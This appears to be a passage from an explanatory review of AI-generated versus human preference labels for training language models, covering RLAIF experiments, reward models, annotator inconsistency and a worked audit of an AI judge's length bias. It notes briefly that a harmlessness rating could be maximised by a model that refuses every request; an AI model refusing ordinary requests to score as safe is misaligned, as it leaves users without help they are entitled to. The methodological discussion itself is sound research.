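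The company's AI annotator, mostly GPT-4, then labelled 85 items. It matched the experts on 64% of them and the outsiders on 44%. The paper compares the 64% with the 70% and concludes that AI labels are less consistent with expert opinion than human labels are. The comparison is unfair because staff had chosen the 85 items by focusing on cases where the experts and outsiders disagreed. On the disputed items, the AI seems to have agreed with the experts more often than with the outsiders, which counts in its favour.

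Even that result is rough, since each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points and the sample can't have consisted only of disputed items. The two rates add up to 108%, which would be impossible if every item were disputed, because an annotator can't match two conflicting labels at once.

The two rows from Bell and colleagues come from the same judge, so the gap between them probably reflects how close the answers were.

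Training a model specifically to predict human preferences can raise its agreement with human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared judges on PPE Preference, a benchmark of real human choices. GPT-4o scored 67.7 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3, while the paper's own 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 77.3. Both general models date from 2024, so current judges may do better.

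### Training on AI labels and on human labels

Agreement between AI and human labels matters mainly because it affects the trained model. Lee and colleagues tested that effect directly by using Google models from 2023 to compare RLAIF with RLHF.

The comparison used three tasks. In the first, the student model summarised Reddit posts, and the human labels came from OpenAI's public set of preferences between summaries. The other two used Anthropic's collection of conversations, in which a person had picked the more helpful or the safer of two replies. For the summary task, the student, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, first learned to imitate summaries from Reddit. For the conversation tasks, it started as a version already trained to follow instructions.

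PaLM 2 Large then labelled the same pairs that people had labelled. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models from the same small starting model, one on the human labels and the other on the AI's soft labels. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the student by reinforcement learning, so the two students' training differed only in the source of the labels.

People ranked the two students' and the starting model's answers to new prompts, with no ties allowed. The table shows how often they preferred the first model named in each row.

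| Comparison | Summaries (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled student over starting model | 71 | 63 |
| Human-labelled student over starting model | 73 | 64 |
| AI-labelled student over human-labelled student | 50 | 52 |

The earlier differences between the two kinds of label were not statistically significant, but on harmful topics the AI-labelled student did significantly better than the human-labelled one. People rated each answer separately and judged 88% of the AI-labelled student's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled student and 64% for the starting model.

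The harmlessness result is weak evidence because the rating did not measure helpfulness, so a model that refused every request would have scored close to 100%. Both students also wrote longer answers than the starting model, which the human raters may have favored, but both still beat it after a correction for length.

The summaries differed in some ways that the totals don't show. The student trained with human labels sometimes made up details, such as the age of a post's author. The student trained with AI labels wrote more run-on sentences, and several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post hadn't asked that. But when people ranked 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the difference between the two students wasn't significant.

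AI labels that match human labels on only 69% of pairs can train a model that people like about as much as one trained on human labels. One reason may be that the human labels contain many random mistakes. The student model may also be too small to show a difference, since slightly better labels won't help a model that can't write much better summaries than it already does.

Lee and colleagues also trained on both kinds of label together, but this did no better than training on human labels alone. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful gain after a correction for length. The researchers advise against relying on AI labels in medicine, law and employment, where they want trained human experts to set the standard.

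The lead of CAPS pairs over the human-labelled HelpSteer3 pairs points the same way, though that comparison is less well controlled.

### The stronger-labeller objection

Sharma and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that a model first trained to imitate another model's answers might improve with AI feedback simply because the labeller is a better model than the one it imitated.

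In many open recipes, a student model first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then learned from GPT-4's preferences. The second stage helped considerably. But when Sharma and colleagues had the student imitate GPT-4's answers from the start, imitation alone matched or beat the full procedure for every base model they tried. Similarly, when they used Claude instead of GPT-4, preference training brought no significant advantage over imitating Claude's answers. They suggest that AI feedback helps when the model that writes the examples is worse than the model that gives the feedback.

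The published abstract is more qualified, stating that the gains from AI feedback vary substantially with the base model, the critic, and how the trained model is tested.

This is a serious objection to the way people measured the value of AI feedback, but the stronger labeller can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues repeated their summary experiment with a labeller the same size as the student. People preferred the resulting model to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the much larger PaLM 2 did the labelling, a difference that wasn't quite significant. The small labeller agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, about 15 points less than PaLM 2, but using it lowered the trained model's win rate by at most a few points.

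In the experiment on helpful conversation, the student began as an exact copy of the labeller. This starting model scored the student's answers during reinforcement learning, and people preferred the trained student to the starting model 66% of the time. No stronger model took part in that training, so the student must have gained something from the starting model's judging, as opposed to its writing.

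These results address only part of the objection, because Lee and colleagues did not test a student model trained only to imitate PaLM 2 Large. Preference training can improve a model but still work less well than training it to copy a stronger model's answers.

In the CLAIR experiment, training on minimal revisions clearly beat imitating GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers at the best checkpoint, but only narrowly on average. In Cai and colleagues' programming experiments, student models that had already learned to imitate GPT-4o did better or worse depending on which model wrote the rejected answers. Imitation doesn't use rejected answers, so this is somewhat better evidence that preference training does more than teach imitation.

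A developer with access to a stronger model can test whether that model's preference labels teach a particular student more than imitating its answers would. The developer has the stronger model answer the same prompts, trains one copy of the student to imitate those answers, and trains another on the preference pairs. If people or an unrelated judge don't rate the second copy higher, the pairs have added nothing beyond what imitation provides. The objection that imitation would work as well is much weaker for a company training the strongest model available, because it has no better model to imitate.

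### Combining human and AI labels

People can label a small part of a dataset and let models label the rest. Skywork AI did this on an unusually large scale for the reward model that scored 77.3. It collected 40 million existing pairs from public datasets, then checked and corrected them in the following cycle.

1. A model describes each pair: the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what the user probably wants, and how to decide.
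2. People label a small set of pairs with the help of these notes. These are the gold labels.
3. Models label a larger set. A reward model learns from these labels, and its developers test it on the gold ones.
4. For each gold pair, a program looks for similar pairs that still need a label, and finds more of them where the reward model did badly.
5. Several models label the new pairs. Their prompt includes similar gold pairs as worked examples, and the final label combines repeated answers from every model.

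In step 4, the program fetches eight similar pairs if the reward model gives the human label a probability *p* of 0.5 or less. Otherwise it fetches 8 × (1 − *p*) pairs, rounded up, which is four pairs when *p* is 0.6 and one when *p* is 0.9.

Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The researchers then processed the remaining millions without further human work, using reward models to decide which existing labels to trust and which pairs the labelling models should label again. They kept 26 million pairs. In an experimental run, they also reversed labels that the process had rejected and added those pairs. This raised the reward model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the public labels had been backwards.

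The researchers tested variations on the first round to find out which part of the process mattered. Filtering the extra pairs with models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 point, which could easily be chance. Having people filter them improved it by 2.3 points over its starting level. Showing the models similar gold examples gave 0.9 points more than letting them label without examples.

That looks like a clear win for people, but a further test shows what "people" means here. The starting reward model scored 71.0.

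| What the human labellers had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The model's notes as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each group of labels covered a different sample of pairs, and reward models trained on those samples already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the 0.4 gain from unaided people is no more convincing than the 0.1 gain from unaided models. The large gain came from people who could look up facts, have a model run code, and consult the best assistants of the day. Under the protocol, they could not leave the decision to a model, but their labels still depended partly on AI advice.

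If the people who made the gold labels consulted a model, a similar model's agreement with those labels partly reflects the first model's influence on them. Any published agreement figure should therefore come with a statement of who made the labels, what they could consult, and whether they saw a model's output before forming their own judgment.

When human time is short, a principle from experimental design can help decide which pairs people should label. Liu and colleagues describe it in their statistical survey of learning from human feedback. Under Bradley-Terry, how much a reward model can learn from a comparison depends partly on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model already assigns to one answer winning. That product is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and less than 0.05 when *p* is 0.95, so other things being equal, a pair at 0.5 is about five times as informative as a pair at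 0.95.

The survey also covers choosing the labeller. Some models give each person a reliability β and multiply the difference in scores by it:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)]\big)$$

If one answer scores 1 point higher than the other, a person with a β of 2 picks it 88% of the time and a person with a β of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Here β measures a person's reliability and is unrelated to the constant in DPO. A human label is most useful when it is uncertain which answer is better and the person is reliable, and a person's reliability can differ by subject.

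Statisticians developed these methods to choose among human labels, but a developer can use the same reasoning to decide which AI labels people should check. Checking only the pairs the AI judge is uncertain about has two risks. The judge may be uncertain because the answers are equally good, so the check wastes a person's time. The judge can also be confidently wrong about other pairs, and nobody would catch those errors. Some of the human checks should therefore go to pairs drawn at random.

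### Whether human labels are the right standard

People don't always rate things consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked in two datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice on a scale of up to 100 points. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such cases in PRISM, the source of the South African example, and in 36% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is.

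One person rated the same exchange ("Hello" answered by "Hi there! How can I help you today?") 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to nearly the same request worded differently.

The paper stresses a higher figure for PRISM: the typical annotator was inconsistent in 56% of cases. Since the rate across all cases is only 20%, the annotators with high rates must account for relatively few cases, and a rate based on few cases is unreliable. The annotators were also rating single items rather than comparing two, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one of two answers is clearly better.

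In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, so the inconsistency didn't simply average out. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The data can't show which verdict was right, but an AI judge's agreement with "the human label" would depend on whose labels the developer kept.

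*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2024) found that when people or models rate answers, the preferences implied by their ratings are inconsistent with those they state when ranking the same answers. An AI judge that compares two answers should therefore be checked against people who also compared them.

People can also consistently favour the wrong thing. Length is a likely example, since it sways human raters as well as AI judges. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen even among experts. It analysed 26,804 choices that more than 736 clinicians made between answers from 13 models, without knowing which model had written which answer. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. For about 5,200 choices, the data include the same clinician's ratings of both answers.

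| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher (%) | Rated equal (%) | Chosen answer rated lower (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 |
| Accuracy | 61.0 | 36.9 | 2.1 |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, because in 46% of choices the preferred answer was no safer than the other. Most of those were ties, however. When a clinician did rate one answer as safer, it was the preferred answer 93% of the time. Doctors rarely chose an answer they considered more dangerous. (They may also have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice, which would make the match look better than it is.)

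The ties are still a problem for training. If two answers are equally safe, something else decides the label, and a student can learn only that. The preferred answers were longer on average. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. The researchers call the first three surface features, but completeness is not superficial in medicine, where a missing warning can do harm.

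The ranking of models shows a larger gap between preference and safety. Clinicians liked GPT-OSS-120B best overall, yet 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were negative, compared with 7.2% for second-ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the models answered different questions, which may explain part of the difference in negative ratings.

Collecting ratings along with each preference reveals such conflicts. When ranking models, Elhassan and colleagues reverse a clinician's choice if the clinician rated the rejected answer as safer or more accurate. For training, dropping the pair is more cautious, because one of the clinician's two judgments must be mistaken and the data doesn't show which.

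How much weight to give human labels depends on what the student should learn. If the goal is a tone that users like, users' choices are close to the right standard by definition. For facts and code, a search or a test is a better standard than anyone's preference. For medical or legal advice, an expert's rating of a specific quality is more useful than the same expert's overall choice.

### An audit of AI labels

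Suppose a developer has 20,000 model-labelled pairs and wants to know how far to trust the labels. The developer draws 400 pairs at random and has people relabel them without seeing the model's labels, with the two answers in each pair shown in random order. The human and model labels agree on 304 pairs, or 76%, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

The average hides a large difference between two kinds of pair.

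| | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chose the longer answer (300 pairs) | 243 | 57 | 81% |
| Model chose the shorter answer (100 pairs) | 39 | 61 | 61% |

The gap is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so it is very unlikely to be chance. People chose the longer answer in 282 of the 400 pairs, or 70.5%, and the model did so in 75%. That difference of 4.5 points is within its margin of error of about 5, so the table doesn't show that the model is biased towards long answers.

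People usually chose the longer answer, so even a model that ignored quality would agree with them more often when it picked the longer one. The labels are least dependable when the model prefers the shorter answer, because people agree with only 61% of those choices.

According to the table, a rule that always picks the longer answer would match people on 70.5% of these pairs, only 5.5 points less than the model. Before paying for a judge, a developer should check how much better the judge is than such a rule.

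The developer needs a second person's label for the same pairs to interpret the 76% agreement. Suppose two people agree on 75% of them. If mistakes are independent, this implies that each person is right about 85% of the time and the model about 87%. Around 13% of the model's labels, or about 2,600 of the 20,000, would then be wrong, even though people disagree with 24% of them. This estimate is too optimistic if people and the model both wrongly favor long answers.

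To find out whether people are rewarding length, the developer can look at their choices between answers of nearly the same length. The developer can also have someone shorten the longer answer in a pair without removing any content, then ask people to choose again. If their choices change, they were rewarding length.

The smaller group in the audit contained only 100 pairs, so its 61% has a margin of error of almost 10 points. A better design draws 200 pairs from each group and weights the results by the groups' true sizes. This cuts the smaller group's margin to about 7 points and barely changes the margin for the overall rate. The same sample can be split by subject, by the judge's confidence or by the model that wrote the chosen answer. With 20 such splits, though, one will probably look significant by chance, so any surprising gap should be confirmed on a fresh sample.

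If the gap holds up, people could relabel only the pairs where the model chose the shorter answer. Relabeling these roughly 5,000 pairs would cost about $3,350 at Lee and colleagues' estimate of $0.67 per human label, compared with $13,400 for the whole set. A single person can also mislabel a pair, so the developer should get a second opinion when the person and the model disagree.

Numbers like these show where two sets of labels differ but don't explain why. Inverse Constitutional AI is one way to look for the reason. It starts from labels and searches for written principles that would produce them, which reverses the usual process. A model reads labelled pairs and proposes rules that could explain each choice, such as "prefer the answer that gives a concrete example". After similar rules are merged, a model applies each one to many pairs, and the rules that reproduce the most labels form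 a short constitution.

In the audit, the developer would do this once for the human labels and once for the AI judge's labels, using the same 400 pairs. If "prefer the answer with more caveats" reproduced many of the judge's labels but few of the human ones, the developer would have good reason to change the judge's instructions and relabel a test batch. The rule would still be only a guess at the cause, because answers with more caveats also tend to be longer. The model that proposes the rules may also miss a preference it shares with the judge.
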